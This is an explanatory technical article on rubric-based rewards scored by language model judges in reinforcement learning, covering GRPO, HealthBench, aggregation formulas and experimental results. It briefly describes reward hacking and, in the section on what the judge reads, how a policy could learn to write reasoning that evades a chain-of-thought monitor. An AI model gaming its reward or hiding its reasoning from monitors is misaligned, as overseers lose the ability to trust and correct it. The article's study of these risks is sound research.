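# Rubric-based grading by language model judges as a reward for open-ended tasks

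## What is a rubric-based reward, and what problem does it solve?

A rubric-based reward is a score used to train a language model on tasks that have no single correct answer, such as giving medical advice or writing a research report. Someone writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good output. A second language model, the judge, checks each output against the rubric, and the resulting score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. The method spread in 2025, after reinforcement learning had produced large gains in mathematics and programming by relying on automatic checks that are not possible for most other work.

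### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Each round starts with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The policy writes several answers, called rollouts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. Each rollout receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's internal parameters to make high-reward rollouts more likely and low-reward ones less likely. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems for reasoning models, describes this loop as pushing the model, over many repetitions, toward whatever passes the check that determines the reward.

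DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained its model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the rollouts for each question with each other. The policy needs no examples of good answers. It learns only from the reward, so any error in the reward affects what it learns.

For mathematics and code, a short program can supply that number. DeepSeek required final answers to mathematics problems in a fixed format so that a program could compare them with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler could run the policy's code against prepared tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models, had already named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its checking function gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The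 roughly 30,000 prompts came from school and competition mathematics and from instructions with constraints that a program can test.

A check of this kind is cheap and gives the same result every time, and it is hard to pass without solving the problem. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. (The check covers only what it checks, of course. The Tulu 3 team found that policies which drifted further from their starting point usually scored worse on the average of all tests.)

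Two excellent replies to a question about a sick child may share hardly a sentence, so comparing a reply with a stored answer fails. A reply can also contain every expected phrase along with one dangerous piece of advice, and no unit test exists to catch it. DeepSeek had the same problem with writing tasks and said that a dependable reward for them is difficult to build. Where it lacked a reliable signal, it had people write training examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

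### Two older substitutes

Before rubrics, developers mostly used a learned reward model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set out the standard method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A team of 40 contractors ranked several outputs from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a separate model to predict which output the contractors would prefer, and used its prediction as the reward. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works for any task on which people can compare two outputs. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no such training.

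The weakness of a reward model trained on preferences is that nobody can read the standard it applies. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had matched the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) pointed out that publishing the labels would not help much, since nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of them. A reward model can also learn the wrong standard. If labellers tend to choose longer answers, it may start to reward length itself. DeepSeek guarded against this by matching the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across 66,000 training pairs. It still used its preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the quality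 of the answers does not.

The other substitute is to ask an existing language model for a grade, for instance from 1 to 10, without using human labels. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this practice. GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. But the researchers warned that a judge grading one answer at a time may miss small differences in quality, and that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

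They also tested whether padding impresses judges. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded copy in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each judged the padded answer better in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. These models are long out of date, so the rates should not be assumed to hold for current ones. A more lasting problem is that a judge asked only for an overall grade has to decide what counts and how much, perhaps differently for each rollout. A developer who sees only a grade of 7 cannot tell what the answer lacked.

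### What a rubric adds

The word comes from education, where a rubric lists what teachers should look for when they mark an essay. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria, each of which a grader can check independently. It separates rubrics into three levels of detail. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, much like the single grade above. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric breaks quality into yes-or-no statements, so the grader decides only whether something is present, not how good it is. Much of the work on rubric rewards uses weighted atomic criteria.

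For example, a user might write that her 74-year-old father, who takes a blood thinner, fell this morning and hit his head. He feels fine, and she asks whether he needs a doctor.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to take him for emergency assessment now, even without symptoms | +10 |
| Explains that blood thinners raise the risk of bleeding inside the skull | +5 |
| Lists warning signs such as confusion, vomiting or a worsening headache | +4 |
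| Asks which blood thinner he takes | +3 |
| Suggests ibuprofen or aspirin for any pain | −8 |

The judge reads a rollout and decides whether it meets each criterion. A reply that meets only the first two criteria earns 15 of 22 possible points. If it also suggests ibuprofen, its score drops to 7. A developer can see which criteria produced the score and can change the rubric by editing a line, whereas changing a learned reward model would require new comparisons from labellers.

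*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) correctly describes a verifiable reward as a rubric with one criterion, which a program checks. Rubric rewards are formally a modest extension of this proven method, but the practical change is larger because a language model has to interpret both the reply and the criterion. It could misread either when judging whether a reply "explains" a risk, whereas a program that compares two numbers does not misread them.

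Rubrics also differ in how closely they fit the task. A fixed rubric applies the same criteria to every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues tried one with items such as whether the response is concise and contains correct information. Such a list takes almost no effort to write and is short enough for people to debate line by line, but it can't include criteria specific to one prompt, such as whether the response mentions blood thinners. Rubrics written for each prompt can include such criteria, but thousands of them are needed. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) places both kinds on a scale from general principles fixed before anyone has seen the prompt, through rubrics for a whole domain, to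 criteria that depend on the prompt.

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by searching the web or operating software. Its last message may be the least important thing it produces, so a success criterion for its task describes the result, such as that a refund has reached the right customer or that every figure in a report has a source. A program can check the refund in a database, which makes that criterion a verifiable reward, but checking whether the sources support the figures requires a judge. Chen and colleagues also describe rubrics for the intermediate steps, meant to catch a model that reaches a correct result by faulty reasoning.

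### Where the method came from

Rubric rewards did not originate in a single paper. Wolfe's technical overview, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes a slow transition in which developers gave judges increasingly detailed instructions.

Using written criteria to steer training goes back at least to Constitutional AI, the 2022 work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. They wrote roughly ten principles in plain language. A language model saw two responses to a harmful request and chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which then supplied the reward, so the principles shaped the reward only indirectly. The work showed that a short, readable text could replace human labels for harmlessness, though people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. In mid-2023, Zheng and colleagues gave evidence that a language model could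 grade open-ended answers about as people would. Shan and Shao credit Rule Based Rewards, a 2024 method, with using natural-language rules directly as rewards for safe behaviour.

Rubrics for individual prompts first became prominent in testing. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) groups OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench with others that grade by structured criteria, including PaperBench and WildBench. Wolfe notes that the developers of MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations, found that judges agreed more with human experts once they had a rubric for each prompt. Also in 2025, Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics as a reward, and *Health-SCORE* (2026) describes a wider shift in medicine from using rubrics for evaluation to using them for training.

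A rubric must meet a higher standard as a training reward than as a test. A benchmark grades a model whose developers may never have looked at the criteria. During training, the same judge grades the policy's responses thousands of times, and any mistake it happens to reward will be reinforced.

### HealthBench

Much of the evidence on rubric rewards comes from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes it, HealthBench has 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a rubric for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 distinct criteria, which cover areas such as clinical accuracy, completeness and communication. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese counterpart, reports that HealthBench has a median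 of 11 criteria per conversation. It also notes that language models generated most of the conversations, so they may be less realistic than the criteria physicians wrote.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, but never zero. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a judge gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and the final score is an average that weights every conversation equally, regardless of rubric length. A harmful reply can score below zero on its conversation. Two subsets are often reported separately. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and 34 criteria that several physicians validated. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations selected for difficulty, on which frontier models of the time scored below 32%.

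OpenAI's HealthBench is a benchmark, but researchers also train on it, and they divide it in different ways. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains on 4,000 randomly chosen conversations and tests on the remaining 1,000. *MetaRubric* (2026) keeps the Hard subset for testing and trains on conversations outside it. In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on other medical prompts and used HealthBench only for testing. In another, they trained on about 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 held-out ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for external evaluation.

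HealthBench scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, since a random thousand conversations is an easier test than the hardest thousand. Also, when training and test rubrics come from the same physicians following the same instructions, a policy can raise its score by learning what those physicians tend to list. Some of what they list is good medicine and some is probably habit, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.

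### From intention to policy

People want something from a response, such as sound advice for a worried daughter, and a rubric puts part of that into words. The judge uses the rubric to give verdicts on a particular rollout, and a formula or the judge itself turns those verdicts into a reward. Training on the reward then changes the policy. Any of these steps can fail even when the others work.

The rubric for the fall, for instance, has no criterion against invented statistics, so a reply with a made-up figure for the risk of bleeding loses no points, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. With a complete rubric, the judge might still accept "keep an eye on him and call a doctor if anything changes" as advice to seek emergency assessment. Even if the verdicts are also right, the points can combine badly. A reply that leaves out the emergency advice but meets the three smaller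 criteria earns 12 points, while one that says only "take him to the emergency department now" earns 10. The policy may also learn nothing from a sensible reward if all the rollouts for a prompt receive the same score, because GRPO then has no better rollout to reinforce.

These failures need separate tests because they need different fixes. Agreement between the judge and physicians on each criterion is evidence about the verdicts, but not about whether the physicians listed the right criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to test the two separately. To test the judging, they kept the rubrics and the rollouts fixed and compared the judge used in training with a panel of three stronger models, so any difference in score came from the judging. To test the rubrics, they compared strong judges that had the rubric with strong judges that assessed the whole answer without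 one. But the judges without a rubric are still language models, standing in for the patients and doctors whose wishes the rubric was meant to capture.

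## How do a judge's verdicts become a training reward?

Developers make choices at every stage between sampling rollouts and updating the policy. Some that seem minor determine which replies the policy learns to repeat.

### What the judge reads

The judge needs the prompt, the rollout and the rubric. The judge prompt that Gunjal and colleagues published for one of their methods contains only these three things. It omits the reference answer that guided the writing of the rubric, so each criterion must include the facts needed to check it. One of their medical rubrics therefore specifies the dose, about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. If the criterion were "recommends a safe dose", the judge would have to work out which doses are safe.

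Showing the judge more information can make it less reliable. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model at Huawei to answer questions about images, but they don't show the judge the image. A judge that saw the image might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never states it.

Developers monitor a policy's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before their reply, for signs of misbehaviour. If the judge also reads this reasoning when it sets the reward, the policy could learn to write reasoning that evades the monitor. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. Under these guidelines, automated graders should not see the reasoning, according to The Indian Express's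 *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had read the reasoning by mistake during some of the training of its recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

### One call or many

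A developer can call the judge once for each criterion or once for the whole rubric. Separate calls keep the judge focused on one criterion at a time, but this takes many more calls. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 rollouts per prompt and grade them with medical rubrics that average 7.5 criteria. Judging each criterion separately would therefore take about 120 calls per prompt, compared with 16 for one call per rollout.

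Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, collect a separate verdict for every rollout and criterion, with 32 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt in each step. Judging took longer than any other stage of training, including generating the rollouts, in every condition they measured.

Yu and colleagues use a judge that grades every criterion in a single call and returns a structured output with a separate record for each. They note that medium-sized language models often struggle to produce long outputs with many fields, so they first trained their own judge, using the median scores of several frontier models as the correct answers. Earlier verdicts may also influence later ones, since the judge writes them all in the same output.

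### From verdicts to a number

In explicit aggregation, a formula combines the verdicts. If a rubric has k criteria with weights w₁ to wₖ, and the verdict v is 1 for a criterion that the rollout satisfies and 0 otherwise, the reward is

r = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The division keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is.

In implicit aggregation, the judge does the combining:

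r = f(prompt, rollout, rubric)

Here f is the judge itself. Gunjal and colleagues prompt it to consider all the criteria together and return a whole number from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. Only labels in the rubric text, such as "Essential" or "Optional", indicate each criterion's importance, so nobody has to tune numerical weights. However, the developer can't see which criteria produced the rating, and with only ten possible grades, some of 16 rollouts must tie. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results from the implicit version, but they think the choice depends on the application because explicit weights are easier to interpret.

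Both formulas need some way to handle things a reply should not do. One is to phrase the criterion positively, so that "avoids suggesting ibuprofen" earns its weight like any other criterion. The other is to describe the fault itself, give it a negative weight, and credit the rollout when the fault is absent. Mahmoud and colleagues do this with

r = (weights of desirable properties present + |weights| of undesirable properties absent) / (sum of all |weights|)

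where the bars mean that the minus sign is dropped. If the judge is consistent, the two treatments give the same number. HealthBench's practice of subtracting points for a fault makes no difference to GRPO either, as long as nobody raises negative scores to zero, because it shifts and stretches all the rewards for a prompt in the same way and leaves the comparison between rollouts unchanged.

A criterion's wording has to agree with the sign of its weight. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase their "Pitfall" criteria positively and add 0.9 when a rollout satisfies one. But a sample pitfall in their appendix begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", which describes a fault. A judge that took this literally would pass a response that left the warning out, and the formula would reward the omission. Their other sample pitfall, from chemistry, is worded as something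 the answer must not assume, so a pass there does indicate a good response. A language model writing 20,000 pitfalls can easily make this mistake, and the reward calculation would not reveal it.

### One group of rollouts, worked through

Return to the 74-year-old who takes a blood thinner and has hit his head. Suppose his daughter's question comes with a shorter rubric, using the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assign to their four categories:

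| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A. Tells her to take him for emergency assessment now | Essential | 1.0 |
| B. Explains that blood thinners raise the risk of bleeding inside the skull | Important | 0.7 |
| C. Asks which blood thinner he takes | Optional | 0.3 |
| D. Avoids suggesting ibuprofen or aspirin | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The weights sum to 2.9. The policy writes four rollouts. Rollout 1 satisfies A, B and D, so its reward is 2.6 / 2.9, or 0.90. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage:

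advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards in a group are identical. The four rollouts here have a mean reward of 0.578 and a population standard deviation of 0.217, so rollout 1 has an advantage of +1.47.

| Rollout | Criteria satisfied | Reward | Advantage | Reward after one wrong verdict | Advantage after one wrong verdict |
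|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D | 0.90 | +1.47 | 0.90 | +1.15 |
| 2 | A, D | 0.66 | +0.36 | 0.66 | −0.04 |
| 3 | C, D | 0.41 | −0.75 | 0.76 | +0.47 |
| 4 | B, C | 0.34 | −1.07 | 0.34 | −1.57 |

The update works on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, A. In the standard form that Yazdani and colleagues set out, the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the average over tokens of

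min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A) − β × KL

The ratio ρ compares the token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the rollout. If A is positive, making the token more likely increases the expression until ρ reaches 1 + c. If A is negative, making the token less likely increases the expression until ρ falls to 1 − c. These limits stop one group of rollouts from changing the policy too much at once. The KL term, which Yu and colleagues omit, measures how far the policy has drifted from a fixed reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

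With correct verdicts, the policy moves toward the two replies that send the man to hospital and away from the other two. Now suppose the judge mistakes rollout 3's advice to watch and wait for advice to seek emergency assessment. The reward for rollout 3 rises to 0.76, which raises the group mean to 0.664, just above rollout 2's reward of 0.655. This one error in 16 verdicts reverses the direction of two of the four updates, as the last two columns of the table show. The policy now moves toward rollout 3 and very slightly away from rollout 2, even though rollout 2 gave the right advice and all of its verdicts were correct.

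Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a trivial judging error into a large advantage. If four rollouts deserve identical rewards and the judge wrongly credits one of them with an extra criterion, that rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. These numbers are the same whether the criterion weighs 0.3 or 1.0, because the error is the only difference within the group. Scattered mistakes may largely cancel over thousands of prompts, but a judge that regularly accepts watch-and-wait advice pushes the policy in the same direction each time.

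### What a weighted sum loses

Adding up verdicts loses information even when every verdict is correct. Under the rubric above, a reply that satisfies A and D earns 1.9 points, and so does one that satisfies B, C and D. The second reply explains the danger, asks about the drug and avoids ibuprofen, but never tells the daughter to take her father in. GRPO gives the two replies the same advantage, although most physicians would surely not rate them equally.

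A criterion also provides no training signal when every rollout in the group passes it or every rollout fails it, because it adds the same amount to each reward and subtracting the mean removes that amount. Across four datasets and three policies, Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every rollout in a group. A developer who collects ten verdicts on each rollout may therefore be training on only three or four of them. The loss is greater for criteria that every rollout fails, because they describe what the policy has yet to learn, whereas the policy already does what is described by the criteria that every rollout passes.

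### Treating the rubric as an exam

Yazdani and colleagues borrow a remedy from educational testing. Examiners who use item response theory estimate a candidate's ability from which questions the candidate answered correctly, as well as from how many. In their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), the criteria are the questions and each rollout is a candidate with an unknown quality z. A criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates good rollouts from poor ones. The probability that a rollout satisfies it is

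P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which climbs from 0 to 1 and passes one half when z equals b. A separate network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and it keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy changes. The reward is the value of z that makes the observed verdicts most probable, after an allowance for the prior assumption that most rollouts lie near zero:

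reward = the z that maximises [sum of log probabilities of the verdicts] − z² / 2σ²

Here σ² is the variance of quality under that prior assumption, so a smaller value holds the estimates closer to zero.

Suppose a rubric has two equally weighted criteria, and a rollout of average quality satisfies the easy one half the time (b = 0) and the hard one about 2% of the time (b = 2). A weighted sum gives 0.5 to a rollout that satisfies either one alone. With a and σ both set to 1, RRT gives about 0.6 to a rollout that satisfies only the hard criterion and about 0.4 to one that satisfies only the easy criterion. Satisfying an additional criterion always raises the reward.

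RRT ignores the weights, which is a concern because a criterion's difficulty is different from its importance. Advice to go to hospital, for example, might be both the easiest criterion to meet and the most important. The method also assumes that all the criteria measure a single underlying quality, which is false for a rubric that rewards both brevity and completeness. Yazdani and colleagues restrict their claims to rubrics that fit this assumption and suggest that several quality scales could be used for the others.

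In the main experiment, on the small model Qwen3.5-4B, RRT raised the average share of criteria satisfied across four datasets by 1.7 percentage points over GRPO with a weighted sum. The score that weights criteria by their assigned points also rose by 1.7, which somewhat eases concern about the weights. But the other two policies showed no similar gain, with differences of −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had a single training run, and the published confidence intervals cover only variation between prompts, so a second run of the main experiment could give a different result. The effect may be modest partly because RRT can separate rollouts only if their verdicts differ on at least one criterion. In groups of eight rollouts, it reduced the share of tied pairs from 5.8% to 3.6% on the medical data, but only from 20.6% to 19.1% on the science data.

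RRT doesn't reliably protect against wrong verdicts either. The researchers corrupted verdicts and compared the resulting advantages with those from the uncorrupted verdicts. When the errors fell on particular criteria, RRT stayed closer to the uncorrupted advantages than a simple count of satisfied criteria did. The simple count did better when the simulated judge was lenient toward longer responses or made errors evenly across all criteria.

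RRT may be more useful for reducing the amount of judging. Because it estimates how informative each verdict would be, it can choose which criterion to judge next, as an adaptive exam chooses the next question, and postpone criteria that the current rollouts will almost certainly pass or fail. With only half the criteria judged, its average score stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric. Judge requests fell by 49% on the medical and science data, and each training step took about a quarter less time. RRT with the full rubric scored about a point higher, so a developer has to choose between most of the score gain and most of the savings. Judging a random half of the criteria lowered ordinary GRPO's score by 2.3 points.

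### Handling each criterion separately

Yu and colleagues observe that many rubrics mix criteria a program could check with criteria it could not. For a question about a photographed timetable, a program can check the departure time, but a judge has to assess the explanation. In their method, when a program can check a criterion, a language model only extracts the relevant value from the response, and the program compares it with the correct one. The language model is not shown the correct value, since it might copy it. A judge scores each of the other criteria 0, 0.5 or 1.

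A program that verifies a criterion must check a value, never a language model's judgement. Otherwise, a developer could have the model decide whether "the man in the red hat stands left of the bicycle" is correct, pass the resulting "true" to the program, and call the criterion verified.

They also rescale each criterion's scores within the group before adding them up. In a transcription task, a response with one mistake and a response with ten might both score above 0.9 for similarity, so the difference would barely affect the sum. With a threshold of 0.5, rescaling spreads similarity scores of 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 out to 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If every rollout scores below the threshold, the best still gets no more than 0.5, so a group of failures cannot earn full credit. Rescaling doesn't change pass-or-fail verdicts, so it doesn't break the ties in the blood-thinner example.

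A third change, from Yu and colleagues, does address them. It divides criteria into essential and additional ones and sets the whole reward to zero if a rollout fails an essential criterion. With A as the only essential criterion, rollouts 3 and 4 would get zero reward for omitting the hospital advice, however much they explained. But a single verdict then has more effect on the reward. If the judge wrongly decides that rollout 3 meets A, that rollout's advantage rises from −0.98 to +0.53, a larger change than under the plain weighted sum, although rollout 2's advantage stays positive.

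The gate and the rescaling also interact oddly. The reward falls to zero when a rollout only partly satisfies two or more essential criteria, and the formulas apply that test to the rescaled scores. A transcription that scored 0.95 on two essential criteria could therefore receive no reward because another rollout in its group scored 0.99 on both.

On 15 tests of image understanding, the method scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training on the final answer alone, depending on the training data. For both methods, Yu and colleagues reported the saved version of the model that did best on those same 15 tests, which probably inflates the absolute scores more than the difference between them. Because the baseline used only verifiable rewards, the result supports adding a rubric to tasks that already have a checkable answer, but it does not show how much the routing, rescaling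 and gate improve on a simpler rubric reward.

### Crediting individual steps

All of these methods still assign one advantage to the whole rollout. In the worked example, rollout 4 correctly explains the risk of bleeding but then suggests ibuprofen, and GRPO makes both passages less likely by the same amount.

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in mathematics. They had each step judged separately in 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model. In solutions with a correct final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would have been reinforced. In solutions with a wrong final answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct but would have been discouraged.

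In their method, the policy writes its solution in numbered steps, and the judge returns two things for each criterion: whether the solution satisfies it, and which step it applies to. Criteria for sound working or for exceptional insight add to a step's score, and known errors subtract from it. The algorithm compares each step's score with the scores for the same step number in the other rollouts, much as GRPO compares whole rollouts, and gives the result only to the tokens in that step. It calculates a separate advantage from the final answer and adds the two:

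token's advantage = advantage from the final answer + advantage of the token's step

Keeping the two parts separate prevents errors in the rubric scores from shifting the average that GRPO compares the final answers against. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was higher than with a single rubric reward, by 3.57 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2.75 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. Training collapsed when the researchers removed the comparison between rollouts at each step.

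Comparing steps by number is rough, since the third step of one solution may serve a different purpose from the third step of another. A bigger obstacle for open-ended tasks is that the first half of the sum requires a final answer that a program can check. A reply to the worried daughter has none, so a developer would have to replace that half with another judgement of the whole reply. Xie and colleagues turned off their models' separate thinking mode, so the steps they graded were part of the visible response. Applying their method to a model's private chain of thought would be in tension with OpenAI's guideline on hidden reasoning, because it would give the judge the text that the guideline withholds.

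## Does training on rubric rewards produce better models?

A rubric reward is worth using only if the trained policy writes better replies than it did before, and better replies than a simpler reward would have produced. Nearly every published experiment reports some gain, but the quality of the measurements varies widely. When one language model supplies the reward and the same model or another grades the finished policy, a higher score could mean that the replies are better or that the policy has learned what language models tend to reward. Grading by an answer key or a panel of human experts gives stronger evidence, but fewer results have been checked this way.

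### The Rubrics as Rewards experiments

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one on their medical prompts and the other on their science prompts, about 20,000 of each. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both using reference answers. A small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, judged the rollouts.

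They also trained policies on other rewards for comparison. In the first, gpt-4o-mini graded each rollout from 1 to 10 without a rubric or reference answer. In the second, it compared the rollout with the reference answer before grading it on the same scale. The third used the short generic rubric described earlier. The first reward is the cleanest comparison with implicit aggregation, because the only difference is whether the judge sees a rubric.

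The medical policy trained with implicit aggregation scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than the one trained on direct grades, and the advantage held across judges of several sizes. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%. Both figures are relative, so the gaps in percentage points are smaller. The advantage over grading against a reference answer was consistent but small. The generic rubric did poorly, and Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to criteria that miss both what a particular prompt requires and the common ways of getting it wrong.

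The HealthBench figure has a weakness: gpt-4o-mini, which had supplied the rewards, also graded the test. It graded the rival policies too, which helps, but the rubric policy had spent its training satisfying gpt-4o-mini's reading of written criteria, and HealthBench rewards exactly that. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key. The researchers ran each policy on it ten times with the options in shuffled order, and used a language model only when a program couldn't find the chosen option in the response. The GPQA gain is much smaller, but it is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. (The error bars cover the ten test runs. They don't cover a second training run, which might have come out differently.)

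### How much the source of the rubric matters

To compare sources of rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench conversations, which already had rubrics from physicians, for training as well as testing.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Direct grade from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Grade against a reference answer | 31.7% |
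| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

A difference of 0.3 points hardly supports the researchers' claim that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperforms grading against a reference answer. Another of their experiments, in which o3-mini wrote rubrics from reference answers, appears to use the same recipe as the best row but scored 37.2%, which suggests that repeating a run can change the score by more than a point. By that standard, the difference between the physicians' rubrics and the best synthetic ones is also too small to count. In a further test, six models wrote rubrics without reference answers, and the resulting policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, compared with 31.7% for reference grading.

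The evidence for an advantage over a direct grade is much stronger. Rubrics written for individual prompts beat it by at least seven points whichever model wrote them, including Qwen-7B-Instruct, which is no larger than the policy (31.9%). So the gain probably doesn't come from a stronger model passing its medical knowledge to the policy through the rubric. More likely, a list makes the judge check many separate criteria, and the policy learns to cover them. HealthBench also scores answers on separate criteria, so covering many of them helps especially on that benchmark.

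The physicians' rubrics had no large advantage, even on a test by the same physicians. This slightly eases the earlier worry that a policy trained on such rubrics mostly learns the physicians' habits.

The experiment that produced the 37.2% also varied the design of the rubric. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls did not change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write weak pitfalls because a policy's typical mistakes are hard to foresee. Removing the pitfalls may also have made no difference because some, like the one about overcorrection, were worded the wrong way round.

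Later HealthBench scores are far higher. Qwen3-14B reached 69.3 after training with *RubricHub*, a rubric dataset of about 110,000 entries. But the model was first fine-tuned on responses selected with rubrics, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Qwen3-14B is also newer and larger than Qwen2.5-7B.

### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared rubrics with a learned reward model, which Gunjal and colleagues did not do. It used 130,000 instructions that real users had given to chatbots. For each one, small models wrote responses of varying quality, and a 72-billion-parameter model turned the ways a response could fail into a weighted checklist of yes-or-no questions.

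The same large model then scored two of the policy's responses on every item from 0 to 100. It scored each item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a short program could check an item, the program's result counted for half of that item's score.

The experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than GRPO, training on the 40% of response pairs with the widest score gap on at least one checklist item. DPO makes the policy more likely to write the better response in a pair and less likely to write the worse one. All the judging happens before training starts, so the policy cannot find the judge's weaknesses by trial and error. The experiment therefore tests whether checklists pick better responses, but not whether they remain reliable under sustained optimization.

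The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Skywork and ArmoRM are learned reward models, and the FollowBench column gives the share of responses that met every constraint.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
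| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklists raised all five test scores. The most informative comparison used the same large model as the judge, a nearly identical prompt and the same 25 scores per response, but no checklist. The policy trained this way got worse on every test.

The paper's title is too strong, though, because Skywork did far better on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard. In both tests, a language model chooses the better of two responses overall, and a model trained on preferences should predict those choices well. The results also depended on showing the large model flawed responses before it wrote the checklists. When it wrote them from the instruction alone, the IFEval gain disappeared and the FollowBench score fell to 72.8.

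Skywork and ArmoRM produced worse policies than the checklist judge on IFEval and FollowBench, but they scored higher on RewardBench, the standard test for reward models. RewardBench measures how often a scorer ranks the response known to be better above the other in a pair. Skywork did so on 98.1% of reasoning pairs and 93.0% of safety pairs, compared with 88.5% and 71.4% for the checklist judge. The checklist judge beat ArmoRM only on the difficult chat pairs.

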